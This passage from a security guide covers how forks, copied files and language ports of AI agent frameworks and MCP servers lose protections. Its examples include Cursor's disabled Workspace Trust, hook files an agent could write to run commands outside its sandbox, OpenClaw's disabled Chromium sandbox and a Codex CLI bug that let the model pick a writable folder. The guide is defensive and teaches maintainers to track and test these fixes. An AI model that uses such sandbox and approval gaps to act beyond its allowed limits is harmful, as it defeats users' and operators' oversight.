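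In August 2025, people and automated systems were still downloading the unrepaired package about 21,000 times a week. By spring 2026, weekly downloads had risen to 61,057, according to *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, a page from Socket, a company that monitors software packages. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, suggests that many people never see the warning because it is in the archived repository and they install the package by following an old tutorial or a chatbot's advice. Pauly sells a competing product, but the explanation is plausible. These figures don't measure the number of users, since many downloads will come from automated tests or small experiments.

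The Postgres case shows that following the original is not always enough for a fork's developers. The original has still not made its next release, and Zed's fork had the fix first, so it makes sense to watch the other active forks as well.

The server for SQLite, a smaller database, had a related flaw. It inserted outside text directly into its database commands, so the database could run that text as instructions. The standard fix is to pass the values separately from the command. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* says the company reported the flaw to Anthropic on June 11, 2025. Anthropic had archived this server too, about two weeks earlier. It replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the repository was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch.

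Trend Micro says that people had forked or copied the server more than 5,000 times before it was archived, and infers that the flaw now exists inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. That inference is shaky because the SQLite server shared a repository with many others, and Trend Micro's figure seems to count forks of the whole repository. MCP Servers' *Sqlite*, a directory entry for the server, shows 5,900 forks for that repository. Someone who forked it for the file or Git server also received the SQLite code but may never have run it. Given what Lefeuvre and colleagues found about popularity, most of the forks probably have few users or none. Nobody has published a count of SQLite servers in real use that still have the flaw.

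Anthropic holds that these servers were never products. In its introduction to the collection, the Model Context Protocol project describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and tells developers to work out their own security requirements. The archive notice, which Pauly quotes, rules out further security updates. Trend Micro accepts that the code was clearly labeled as a reference implementation.

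This seems partly fair, since nobody can maintain every example forever. But examples are meant to be copied, and the same introduction describes the Postgres server as offering "read-only database access", the property that failed. Anyone who forks reference code should assume from the start that they alone will have to fix it.

### ShadowMQ and the problem of copied files

Git can show where a fork came from, but copied files often carry no such record. The best-documented case in AI software is ShadowMQ, Oligo Security's name for a group of flaws in serving frameworks, the programs that run a model on one or more servers and answer requests to it. Developers of serving frameworks borrow code in much the same way as developers of sandboxes and agent frameworks.

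The parts of a serving framework send each other messages. Several frameworks packed these messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, and accepted them over the network without checking who had sent them. This design relied on the connection being reachable only by trusted parts of the same system. Where outsiders could reach it, they could run their own code on the server.

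Oligo first reported the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. The affected file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo offers less evidence of copying for the other frameworks. The Hacker News reports direct copying in "at least a few cases". Some of the developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

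Meta responded by switching to JSON, which contains only data, and Modular switched to a similar format. Nvidia added a check that each message comes from someone with the right key. According to Oligo, Sarathi-Serve remained unfixed and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

Oligo lists vLLM as fixed, but according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, which contained the flaw. It was already off by default, and the repair would have required large changes. They recommended a secure network for anyone still using it. The new engine doesn't have the flaw. This was a reasonable choice for vLLM's users, but it left a project with a copy of the old file without a fix to copy. Its developers would have to notice the advisory and write their own fix.

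SGLang's later history suggests that repairing the copied file is not enough either. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, described the same unsafe use of pickle in two other network components of SGLang. Version 0.5.10 addressed both cases. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described it in another component, with no patch available. The maintainers had begun moving to a safer format, but the old one was still the default. CERT/CC did not say in its notes whether these components contained copied code. Either way, a developer who finds a flaw in a borrowed file should search the rest of the project for the same mistake, including code that wasn't copied.

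### Keeping track of fixes

The work starts with a record of where the code came from. For a fork, this is the identifier of the last commit it shares with the original, which Git can find at any time. For a copied file or component, the developer should note the project, the file's path, the exact commit and any changes made since. A comment such as "Adapted from vLLM" helps, but it omits the version, so nobody can tell from it which fixes the copy already has. If the record is missing, comparing the copy with old versions of the original file will usually narrow down which version it came from.

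The developer should then go through every advisory that the original has published, including those from before the fork, and check whether the fork has the fix. An older advisory can still apply if the fork started from an old release branch. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues on 26 popular projects, in which 80% of the combinations of a flaw and a maintained branch had no patch.

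After that, a named person has to review each new advisory. As the Bitcoin forks show, that person should also read the original's commits to security-relevant code, because many fixes never get an advisory. For an agent framework, that means at least the code that starts programs, checks paths, sets up containers and asks for approval. If the original is inactive, its other forks are the best place to look for fixes. A developer who finds and fixes a flaw first should also report it to the original's maintainers, which in some cases is a legal duty.

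The researchers' audit is a good procedure to copy. For each flaw, they read the description and the fix, then checked whether the fork's code lacked each changed piece. This takes longer than looking at the history, but it catches the mistake in fork C, where a merge appeared to bring in a fix but didn't.

The result goes into a log. For a fork of OpenClaw, some entries might look like this:

| Flaw in the original | Does it affect the fork? | What the developers did | How they checked |
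|---|---|---|---|
| The framework passes container settings to Docker unchecked | Yes | Merged the original's fix and added the same check to the fork's own start-up code | A test with a forbidden setting, which the fork must refuse |
| A chat service identifies senders by a name they can change | No, the fork removed that service | Nothing, but will look again if the service returns | Code search |
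| The skill installer can write outside its folder | Yes, in a rewritten installer | Wrote their own fix and named the advisory in the commit message | A test installation in a scratch folder |
| The command filter misses shortened option names | Not known yet | Turned off automatic approval until someone has checked | Open |

The OpenClaw fix in the first entry was almost all new code, so it might merge into a fork without any conflict. But if the fork's developers had added a second way of starting containers, the new checks wouldn't apply to it. The log should therefore include a test of the guarantee as well as the commit that brought in the fix.

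Naming the CVE or advisory in the commit message, as in the third entry, takes a few seconds. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend it for any fix that isn't a merge or a cherry-pick, because it lets others recognize the fix. Recording why a flaw doesn't apply is just as useful, since the reason may stop being true. An entry isn't finished until users can install the repaired version, which never became possible with Anthropic's repair of the Postgres server.

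### When merging stops working

Changing borrowed code or falling behind on upstream updates increases the chance that the next fix will conflict with a fork's copy. Yi and colleagues found nine cases in which a fork still had a flaw that Bitcoin had fixed, but its copy of the code was too old for the fix to match.

A fork that falls behind also misses updates to the components inside the original. In 2025, OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork* examined Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors forked from Microsoft's VS Code. Both were four minor versions behind VS Code, so their version of Chromium, the browser engine inside the editor, was six major releases out of date and had at least 80 known flaws. VS Code itself was up to date. OX Security, which sells security products, concedes that a browser flaw may not matter in a desktop application. Someone would still have to check all 80 to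 find out which ones do.

There doesn't seem to be an established threshold for when to give up on merging. Developers can test whether it is still practical by trying to apply the original's last five or so security fixes to their fork. If most apply with small adjustments, regular merging is still the least work, and frequent small merges will probably be easier than a large one every year. If most need rewriting, the fork has diverged too far for merging to be useful, and the developers should plan to write each fix themselves.

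Maintainers can also reduce the distance between a fork and the original. They can start again from the original's current version and reapply only the changes the fork needs, preferably in separate files. Or they can replace the most heavily modified security component with an unmodified package, which tools like Dependabot can then track. Both approaches take a lot of work up front but make later fixes easier to apply.

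Some teams won't have the people to do any of this, and neither did most of the maintainers who confirmed flaws to Lefeuvre and colleagues. Retiring the fork is then more honest than leaving it online looking maintained. A warning that the fork is retired should appear wherever people install the software, including the package registry, and should name a maintained alternative if there is one. If the repository already contains a fix, the developers should publish a final release with it before they archive the project.

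## Checking changed defaults, hosting and added features

A fork's developers can apply every fix from the original and still lose a guarantee without changing the code that enforces it. They may ship that code switched off, run it somewhere it can't work, or add a feature that gives the agent a way around it. Comparing the two projects' security code won't reveal any of these problems. There may also be no advisory, because the original has no flaw.

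### Workspace Trust in Cursor

Files in a project can make a code editor run programs. For example, they can define tasks that start when someone opens the folder, or settings that name the program used to check a certain kind of file. Microsoft added Workspace Trust to VS Code so that a stranger's project couldn't use these to run code unnoticed. When users open a new folder, VS Code prompts them to choose whether to trust it, and runs nothing from the folder automatically until they agree.

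Cursor inherited this check from VS Code, but its developers turned it off by default. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* reported in September 2025 that a project could therefore run code with the user's rights, without any prompt, as soon as the user opened the folder. An earlier warning, Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, showed that a project's settings could have the same effect when the user merely viewed a file. It also traced the complaint to a GitHub issue from November 2023, where a maintainer had replied that users could turn the check on themselves.

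Cursor has given several reasons for its choice. It told Oasis Security that Workspace Trust disables AI features, which may be the main reason people use the editor, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). Cursor's *安全性*, the Chinese version of its security page, adds that users might confuse Workspace Trust's restricted mode with Cursor's Privacy Mode, which controls what happens to their code on company servers. The page also calls Workspace Trust hard to understand because it protects against malicious folders but not malicious extensions.

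The default hasn't changed. In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still listed Workspace Trust as off and advised people to open untrusted projects in a basic text editor. By November, Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommended that organizations enforce the check on their computers, but use restricted mode only for "truly untrusted" folders, not for everyday work. In the list of guarantees, responsibility for meeting this condition has moved from the editor's developers to the user or the user's employer.

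According to Cursor's security page, its developers merge every second main release of VS Code and apply serious security fixes sooner. Merging can't restore the check, though, because VS Code has nothing to fix. The same page lists another changed default. VS Code verifies the signatures of downloaded extensions, and Cursor did not. Anyone who turned verification on in Cursor got a failure message with every download, so the setting was no use. Cursor's November guide lists signature verification as an option for organizations.

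### The case for a looser default

Cursor's reasons deserve some weight, because a check that stops the product from doing its job won't stay on for long, and people who see the same question for every project will probably stop reading it. Cursor's command-line agent does ask for trust, and in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user wants to skip the question. The reply suggests trusting a parent folder once, after which every project inside it, including any added later, opens without a prompt. This is convenient, but it in effect turns the check off for any downloaded projects the developer keeps in that folder.

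Other products suggest that an agent can still work when a product has a trust check. According to *Workspace trust*, IBM's coding agent Bob works in an untrusted folder, but it asks before using any tool, ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to the project's MCP servers. Zed made a restricted mode the default in its editor in December 2025. This mode doesn't apply the project's settings or start the programs they specify until the user trusts the project. The conflict in Cursor therefore seems to come from how its AI features fit into VS Code's restricted mode.

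Oasis Security also recommends a narrower setting that turns off only automatic tasks. This wouldn't affect the AI features, though it probably wouldn't stop the settings Imperva described. If a fork's developers have to loosen a default, they should find the smallest part that causes the trouble and loosen only that.

### What a filter does with an unknown command

Some defaults don't appear in any settings menu, such as how a command filter treats commands it doesn't recognize. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document and messaging services, and also analyzed the source code of OpenClaw and Gemini CLI. They report that OpenClaw's filter permits six listed commands and denies others by default. Approval for any other command expires after 30 minutes.

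A blocking list, such as Gemini CLI's, has the opposite default and allows whatever it doesn't match. The framework also needs a rule for when the checking code crashes or can't read a command, and the filter gives protection in those cases only if it fails closed, meaning it blocks the command. A developer who copies the list of commands but not these two rules could end up with a weaker filter that still passes every ordinary test, so the inventory should record both rules.

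The benchmark's results don't measure how much these defaults matter. Its pilot consisted of 1,200 runs with Gemini CLI and one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so failures there can't be attributed to the framework rather than the model. The main experiment covered six models and four frameworks, but the frameworks could differ in their tools, safety checks and command rules all at once. Even with OpenClaw's strict default, the five best models had unsafe action rates of 7% to 23%. Unsafe actions include forwarding confidential data, which an agent may be able to do with permitted commands.

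According to OpenClaw's documentation, commands run without a prompt by default, which is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description. The two may refer to different versions or settings. Someone forking OpenClaw can't settle this by reading and has to check the default in a running copy.

### A browser without its own sandbox

Chromium displays web pages in separate processes called renderers. Its developers assume attackers will sometimes take over a renderer, because it has to interpret whatever a website sends. They therefore use the operating system to restrict what a renderer can reach, so an attacker needs a second flaw to get further.

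OpenClaw can give an agent a Chromium browser in a Docker container. Before version 2026.2.21, it started this browser with Chromium's sandbox switched off. OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-43X4-G22P-3HRQ* (2026), explains that an attacker who took over a renderer therefore didn't need a second flaw to escape Chromium's sandbox. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-32046, was in a single start-up option rather than in Chromium's code.

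OpenClaw's developers fixed this by removing the option from the start-up script and adding a setting for operators who want the sandbox off. They also made OpenClaw flag browser containers that an older version had created. A container keeps the settings it started with, so updating the framework alone would have left those containers unprotected.

A week later, the developers turned the browser's sandbox off again. Their *fix*, dated February 28, 2026, applies the new setting to every browser container that OpenClaw creates. In a code comment, they explain that Chromium's sandbox needs privileges that Docker doesn't grant by default, and say that running without it is safe because "the container itself provides isolation". They also added a test for the setting, so restoring the sandbox will make that test fail.

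This decision is defensible because giving the container more privileges so that Chromium's sandbox can work might weaken the boundary around the host, which matters more to most users. But according to OpenClaw's manual, the browser's container has its own Docker network, while those for other tools have none by default. By default, the browser's container also gets every folder attached for the other tools. A malicious page that took over a renderer could probably read those folders and send their contents away without leaving the container. The developers' reasoning depends on which folders the operator attaches, so the inventory should record that condition.

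Vulnerability databases are little help with a case like this. The CVE record in GCVE (2026) lists every version from 2026.2.21 onward as unaffected, although the later change brought back the state that the advisory described. Severity scores also differ. VulnCheck, the company that issued the CVE number, gave it 4.8 or 5.3 depending on the scoring system, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8. VulnCheck assumed an attacker with local access and little to gain, and the US database assumed a network attack that causes severe damage. A network attack seems more realistic because a browser loads pages from the network, but the US database's estimate of the damage seems to overlook the container.

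### Comparing effective settings

Changed defaults and changed hosting both require comparing the settings actually in force in the original and the derivative. The documentation isn't enough. OpenClaw's manual from early March 2026 lists one container per session as the default. Its June manual lists one per agent, which means an agent's separate conversations share a container. Either the default changed in those three months or one of the manuals was wrong.

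The comparison takes five steps:

1. Install both projects on clean machines, without any settings files from earlier use. Then install an old version of the derivative and update it, since old settings and containers can survive an update.
2. Record the effective settings, meaning the values that remain after the program has combined its built-in defaults with configuration files, environment variables, start-up options and company policies. OpenClaw has a command that prints the sandbox mode and tool rules in force. For a bundled program such as a browser, look at the options of the running process.
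3. Compare the two lists, including settings that exist in only one project. A missing setting may mean that the protection behind it is missing too.
4. Repeat this for every host and every way of starting the framework.
5. For each difference, write down which guarantee it affects, why the developers made the change and who now has to make the condition true. Then confirm the result with a harmless test, such as a project whose automatic task would create an empty file if it ran.

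The fourth step is easy to skip. Claude Code checks whether the user trusts a new project, but according to Anthropic's documentation, this check is off when the program runs non-interactively, with one exception. An automated service built on Claude Code will therefore normally run without a check that was present in every manual trial. Protections also differ between hosts. OpenClaw can run its tools in a local Docker container or on a remote machine over SSH. Its Docker settings don't apply to the remote machine, where network access depends on how that machine is set up. An operator who relied on Docker's "no network" default and then moved the tools to a remote machine could lose that limit without changing any security setting.

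For the cases so far, the record of differences might look like this:

| Protection | Original setting | Changed setting | Reason for the change | Who must now provide the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Trust | On in VS Code | Off in Cursor | Restricted mode breaks AI features, and users may misunderstand it | User or employer |
| Verification of extension signatures | On in VS Code | Off in Cursor | Cursor did not yet support it | User, by choosing extensions carefully |
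| Chromium's own sandbox | On in Chromium | Off in OpenClaw's browser container after the February 28 change | Docker doesn't grant the privileges it needs | Operator, through the container's folders and network |
| Trust check for new projects | On in Claude Code's interactive mode | Off in most non-interactive runs | Presumably, nobody is there to answer | Whoever builds the automated service |

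A difference in this table isn't necessarily a flaw, because the developers may have a good reason for it and another protection in place. An empty cell in the last column is more worrying because it means nothing has replaced the original protection.

### Another product's hook file

A hook is a command that an agent framework runs automatically at a set point, for example to tidy the code after each edit. Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file in the project folder. Cursor's developers made their editor read these files too, presumably so that people who used both products wouldn't have to write their hooks twice.

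Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run these hooks without asking the user for specific approval. According to Cursor's advisory, cited as the source for the CVE-2026-48124 record in GCVE (2026), the file could arrive with a malicious project, or the agent could create it while working. In both cases the commands would run with the user's rights when the agent finished its turn, which could take them outside the sandbox. The record rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 and lists no known attacks.

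Cursor's support for Claude's hooks broke the invariant that code inside the sandbox must not be able to write to a file that can start programs outside it. Before Cursor added this support, the file was harmless to its users because the editor treated it as ordinary text. The new feature made the file dangerous, although neither the file nor the sandbox had changed. Most of the sandbox escapes that Cohen and colleagues presented follow the same pattern.

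Cursor currently lets agents edit files in the workspace without approval, except for configuration files. An exception like this protects only the files that someone has classed as configuration, and developers can easily forget a format that belongs to another company's product. They can restore the invariant by making the file read-only for the agent. If the agent has a good reason to edit it, the framework can instead show the user the exact commands and ask before running them. It must then ask again whenever the file changes, or the agent could alter a hook that the user has already approved.

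### Listing the files that can start programs

The check for added compatibility is a list of every file format that can cause the framework to run something. For each one, the list should show when the framework reads the file, what it can start, whether the agent can write to it and what stands in between. Cursor's published flaws show how many such formats one editor can have:

| What the project supplies | When Cursor could run it | What Cursor's developers did |
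|---|---|---|
| A task that starts automatically | When the user opened the folder | Left Workspace Trust off and explained how to turn it on |
| A setting that names a program for checking files | When the user viewed a matching file | The same |
| A file that starts a server (CVE-2025-64109) | When the user opened the project | Fixed it in 2025 |
| A setup command for an extra working copy | Before the user answered the trust prompt | Moved it behind the prompt |
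| Claude's hooks (CVE-2026-48124) | When the agent finished its turn | Fixed it in version 3.0.0 |

The list should also include inherited file formats. NVD's *CVE-2025-61590 Detail* describes a flaw in Cursor 1.6 and earlier involving VS Code workspace files, which store settings for a group of folders. Once Cursor's developers added an agent to the editor, they needed to check whether the agent could write to these files.

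To build the list, a developer can find every place where the code reads a project file and trace whether each value ends up in a command. Other vendors' trust checks can provide more candidates. Zed holds back MCP servers and language servers (helper programs that analyze code). Snowflake's *Security*, an overview for its CoCo Desktop agent, also includes hooks, subagents (helper agents that the main one can call), skills, prompt files and the project's written instructions for the agent. The last few contain text for the model and don't start programs directly, but they still belong in the list, with a note that any command they lead to must pass through the normal tool checks.

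### Repeating the inventory

A list like this goes out of date when developers add a feature. The fourth row of the table comes from Cursor's support for Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor's developers released this feature five months after fixing the server file in the third row, and a file in the same folder could again start a program too early. Turning on the sandbox when starting Cursor didn't prevent this.

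The developers fixed the new flaw within three days of Manifold's report but later closed the report as merely informative. They argued that the user first has to download or open a malicious project, and that the report hadn't demonstrated a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold replied that downloading projects is what the product is for. Manifold has the better argument, since a trust prompt is meant to protect people who open a stranger's project.

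Going through the full inventory after every small change would be too much work for most teams. Reviewers only need to ask a few questions about each change. Does it read a new kind of file from the project? Does it start a program in a new place, or add another way to run the framework? Does it change a default, even for only one host? If any answer is yes, the developer updates the affected entries and repeats the settings comparison for that part before the release. For OpenClaw's browser change of February 28, the answer to the last question would have been yes, and the reviewer could then have checked which folders and networks the container exposes.

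## Porting a sandbox to another language or platform

Porting a framework also replaces the standard library that its checks rely on, and sometimes the operating system. A function in the new library may do almost the same thing as the old one, but the two tend to differ on unusual inputs, which ordinary tests leave out and attackers look for.

Suppose a framework confines its file tools to the folder `/work`. The original, written in Rust, resolves each requested path and then checks it with `Path::starts_with`, which compares whole folder names. Someone porting the code to JavaScript would naturally use `startsWith`, which compares text. Because `/work-old` begins with the text `/work`, the port would treat that folder as part of the workspace.

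| Requested path | Compare text | Compare whole folder names | Resolve the path, then compare whole folder names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/notes.txt` | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `/work-old/notes.txt` | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| `/work/../work-old/notes.txt` | Allow | Allow | Deny |

The two dots in the last path mean "go up one folder", so that path also leads to `/work-old`. The correct check first resolves the path, including any symbolic links, then accepts it only if it is the workspace's own path or begins with that path followed by a separator. The framework has to resolve the workspace's path too. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a check that resolved only the requested path would refuse every file in a workspace under `/tmp`.

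### Where languages and systems differ

Frameworks often join the workspace's path to one that the model supplies. If the model supplies an absolute path, Node.js's `join` function places it under the workspace, but the usual functions in Python and Rust discard the workspace and keep the model's path. A line-by-line translation from JavaScript to Python can therefore lose a restriction that nobody added deliberately.

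Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalization in file names, while Linux doesn't. On Windows, a case-sensitive check against a list of permitted folders will be too strict. The same check against a list of forbidden folders is more dangerous, because a forbidden folder's name written with different capitals will pass the check but still refer to that folder.

An accented letter in a file name can be one character or a plain letter followed by an accent. macOS treats the two spellings as the same file name, but Linux usually doesn't. Linux also allows file names that aren't valid text. If a port converts such a name to text and replaces the unreadable parts, it may check one name and open another.

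When a check fails in Python, it usually raises an exception, which stops the action unless other code catches it. In Go, a function returns an error as a value that the caller can ignore, so a translated check could fail without stopping the action. Codex CLI once handled an error safely, in code that OpenAI's *feat* later replaced. If the program couldn't determine its current folder, it logged an error and added no write access for that folder. A translation that used a default folder instead would have granted write access rather than failing closed.

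**Starting programs.** On Linux, Codex CLI used to apply its limits to a single thread, and the command it started from that thread inherited them. On macOS it used a separate helper program. OpenAI (2025) later switched Linux to a helper too, partly because two designs were harder to reason about. The single-thread design would be risky to translate into a language such as Go, which moves work between threads automatically, because the port could restrict one thread and start the command from an unrestricted one.

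Deserialization and path handling already produce many flaws in AI software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related tools. It counted 22 cases of unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) and 18 in which a file path could lead outside its permitted folder. It found no new kind of coding flaw specific to language models. The study didn't check whether any of the code had been ported.

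Of those advisories, 162 concerned Python packages, 96 concerned JavaScript packages and only 3 concerned Rust. Someone porting a Python framework to Rust will find few warnings for Rust and should read the Python ones, since the low count doesn't mean that Rust code is safer.

### Flaws that several language editions share

LangChain, a framework for building agents, has Python and JavaScript editions. Both can serialize objects (convert them to text for storage) and rebuild them later. A reserved key in the text marks LangChain's own objects. The invariant is that only LangChain can add this mark. If a user's data contains the same key, LangChain has to escape the data, altering it so that the loading code treats it as plain data.

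According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the Python edition of LangChain didn't escape the key that marks LangChain's own serialized objects, so it could treat a user's data as a genuine LangChain object and an attacker could extract secrets. NVD's *CVE-2025-68665 Detail* describes the same omission in the JavaScript edition. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix the Python edition, according to NVD (2025). The JavaScript developers added a function that escapes the key, as the code reproduced by SentinelOne shows.

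The flawed code ran under different conditions in Python and JavaScript. In JavaScript, the flaw was in an object's `toJSON` method, which the language's standard function for producing JSON calls automatically, so a program could produce unsafe text without calling any LangChain function by name. A developer porting the Python fix to JavaScript couldn't have found every affected place by searching for the Python functions' counterparts.

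The official software development kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), libraries for writing MCP servers and clients, are a broader case. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer and accept web requests without a password. Their users rely on websites being unable to call the server's tools. Browsers normally keep websites away from local programs, but DNS rebinding gets around this by misusing the system that turns site names into addresses. A server can protect itself by checking the request's headers, which show the address the browser meant to reach and the site the request came from.

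OSV's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol TypeScript SDK* (2025) reported on December 2, 2025 that the TypeScript kit left this protection off. NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* describes the same default in Python. Three more languages had the problem in some form:

| Kit | CVE | State before the fix | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 |
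| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | No check of which site sent the request | 1.0.0 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | No check of the address the request was meant for | 1.4.0 |

Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* quotes the protocol's specification, which states the condition explicitly: "Servers MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections". Developers in five languages still shipped kits that didn't enforce it by default. The Go advisory, in GitHub (2026), came out on April 1, 2026, four months after the TypeScript one. The Java notice followed a week later, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-42559* (2026) reported the Rust flaw on May 6. Anyone who maintained or had ported one of these kits could have checked their own after the TypeScript advisory in December.

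According to GitLab, the Python repair automatically protects local servers created with the kit's high-level interface, but developers who build on its lower-level parts still have to configure the protection themselves. A derivative framework built on those parts could upgrade to the repaired version and remain unprotected.

The flaws in LangChain and the protocol kits may have spread through translated code or through a shared design, and the public record doesn't show which. Either way, a flaw in one language edition is a good reason to test all the others.

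### A flaw that came from Go's JSON library

The Go kit also had a flaw that came from Go's standard JSON library. MCP programs exchange messages in JSON, and the specification defines the exact field names. Every program that reads a message must find the same fields in it, but Go's library ignores capitalization when it matches names. GitHub's *CVE-2026-27896* explains that the library also treats two unusual Unicode characters as the letters "s" and "k".

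A security filter between the client and the server might look for the exact field name, find nothing and pass the message on to a Go server that accepts the odd spelling. Go's library was working as designed, and a programmer could have written code for the Go kit that looked just like correct code in another language.

The developers of the Go kit switched to a case-sensitive library in version 1.3.1, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27896*. GitHub's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* explains that the new library ignored a certain invisible character at the end of a name. If a message contained the name both with and without that character, the later one replaced the earlier. The Go Vulnerability Database lists version 1.4.1 as the fix. Switching libraries is also a port, even within one language, so the developers needed to repeat the comparison after their repair.

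Microsoft's agent framework Semantic Kernel has .NET and Python editions. In May 2026, the security blog Security Unlocked reported two flaws in the framework, CVE-2026-25592 and CVE-2026-26030. It lists .NET 1.71.0 and Python 1.39.4 as the fixed versions but doesn't specify which flaw affected which edition. That isn't enough to conclude that either flaw came from porting code between languages.

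### Codex CLI and the folder chosen by the model

OpenAI first wrote Codex CLI in TypeScript and moved it to Rust in 2025. Better access to the operating system's sandboxing was one of the reasons, according to heise online's *Security and performance*. The port added a guarantee on Linux, where the Rust version used Landlock. Techzine reports that the TypeScript version had no built-in sandbox on Linux and that OpenAI recommended running it in a container. From version 0.20.0, the npm package ran only the Rust program, and OpenAI removed the TypeScript code.

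In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed CVE-2025-59532, a sandbox bug in Codex CLI. Commands were supposed to write only inside the folder where the user started the session and a few other permitted places, such as temporary folders. When the model requests a command, it can name a folder to run it in. GitHub's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) explains that Codex CLI could treat this folder as writable even if it was outside the user's folder, which let the model choose where it could write. The block on network access still worked. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and gives GitHub's severity score of 8.6.

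The code's history suggests that the port to Rust did not cause the vulnerability, although the affected versions span the switch. Neither the advisory nor NVD's record links the vulnerability to the port. OpenAI's TypeScript code kept the list of writable folders separate from the command's options. The early Rust code also kept them separate, by using the folder where Codex itself was running as the writable folder.

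On May 4, 2025, a change called *feat* made Codex pass its working folder along explicitly (OpenAI, 2025). The developers wanted Codex to run as an MCP server, which might start in one folder and work for a user in another. But the code that set up the sandbox received the same folder as the command, and the model could choose that folder. A comment in the same change gives the correct rule, that the sandbox's limits depend on the session's folder, which the code that ran commands didn't follow.

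The repair fits this explanation. On September 18, OpenAI (2025) gave the command and the sandbox separate folders and added a test to confirm that Codex keeps them apart. OpenAI's description of the repair doesn't identify the change that introduced the flaw, so the link to May 4 remains an inference from the code. If that inference is right, the translation preserved the invariant, and the developers later broke it by adding a new way to run the program.

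The same change contains a clearer example of something lost in the port. Its developer suspected that the Rust version still ignored the requested folder when applying file edits, and noted that the team had already fixed this in TypeScript. OpenAI didn't describe it as a security flaw, but a port that starts from an older copy of the code, or from a developer's memory of it, can lose a security fix in the same way. OpenAI was still fixing bugs in the TypeScript version during the move, so each fix needed checking in Rust.

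In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) removed a special permission meaning "current folder" because the term was still causing confusion about which folder the limits started from. In another change, OpenAI gave command folders their own data type that holds only full paths, so the compiler now catches some mistakes that programmers previously had to avoid by being careful.

### The same setting on another operating system

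A port to another platform can lose a guarantee even if it keeps the language and most of the code. For example, when Codex CLI's developers introduced a read-only rule for the project's version history on August 1, 2025, it covered only macOS. They left Linux for a later change, and until then the same setting did not protect the history there.

This was difficult partly because not every mechanism can express such an exception. According to OpenAI's notes on the Linux sandbox, Codex now uses Bubblewrap for any policy with a protected folder inside a writable one, and uses the older Landlock code only where that wouldn't change the policy's meaning. This is a good rule for any port. If the new platform can't enforce a limit exactly, the framework should choose another mechanism or refuse to run, and never silently approximate the limit.

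Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, joined the Codex team in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Codex has since gained a native Windows sandbox.

A port can also be too strict at first. Codex's network limit on Linux blocked a type of local connection between programs on the same machine, which stopped a common Rust code checker from running. In August 2025 the developers allowed these connections and added tests. They also noted that they should still make sure a command couldn't inherit an open network connection. Loosening the limit was reasonable, but an unresolved question like that belongs in the list of guarantees with a named owner, because otherwise it will probably be recorded only in the commit message.

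The list therefore needs a separate entry for each operating system the framework supports. "Commands write only inside the workspace" may be true on macOS, partly true on Linux and false on Windows.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

The most direct way to find such differences is to give the original and the port the same inputs and compare what they allow. This is called differential testing. It works even if nobody has written down the rules, because the original's results serve as the expected results.

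1. Add a small test interface to each version. It should accept a tool call and report whether the framework would allow it, deny it or ask the user. If the operating system enforces the limit, the test has to attempt the action, so run it on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it.
2. Collect inputs. The original's tests and past advisories are a good start, along with ordinary tool calls from its logs. Then vary them: change the capitals in a path, add a link, repeat a field in a message. Include failures as well, such as a missing workspace or a sandbox program that isn't installed.
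3. Give both versions the same files, settings and current folder, and restore them before every test. Otherwise the results will differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the port.
4. Record the decision and what happened on the disk. A crash is a separate result, since what matters is whether the action went ahead afterwards.
5. Investigate each difference, beginning with anything that the port allows and the original denies.

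For an imaginary port, the results might include these:

| Input | Original | Port | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file in `/work-old` | Deny | Allow | Does the rule compare folder names or text? |
| A full path where the tool expects a partial one | Allow, and write inside the workspace | Allow, and write outside it | May the model's path replace the workspace? |
| A field name in capitals | Deny | Allow | Must field names match exactly? |
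| The workspace no longer exists | Deny | Allow | What happens when the check itself fails? |
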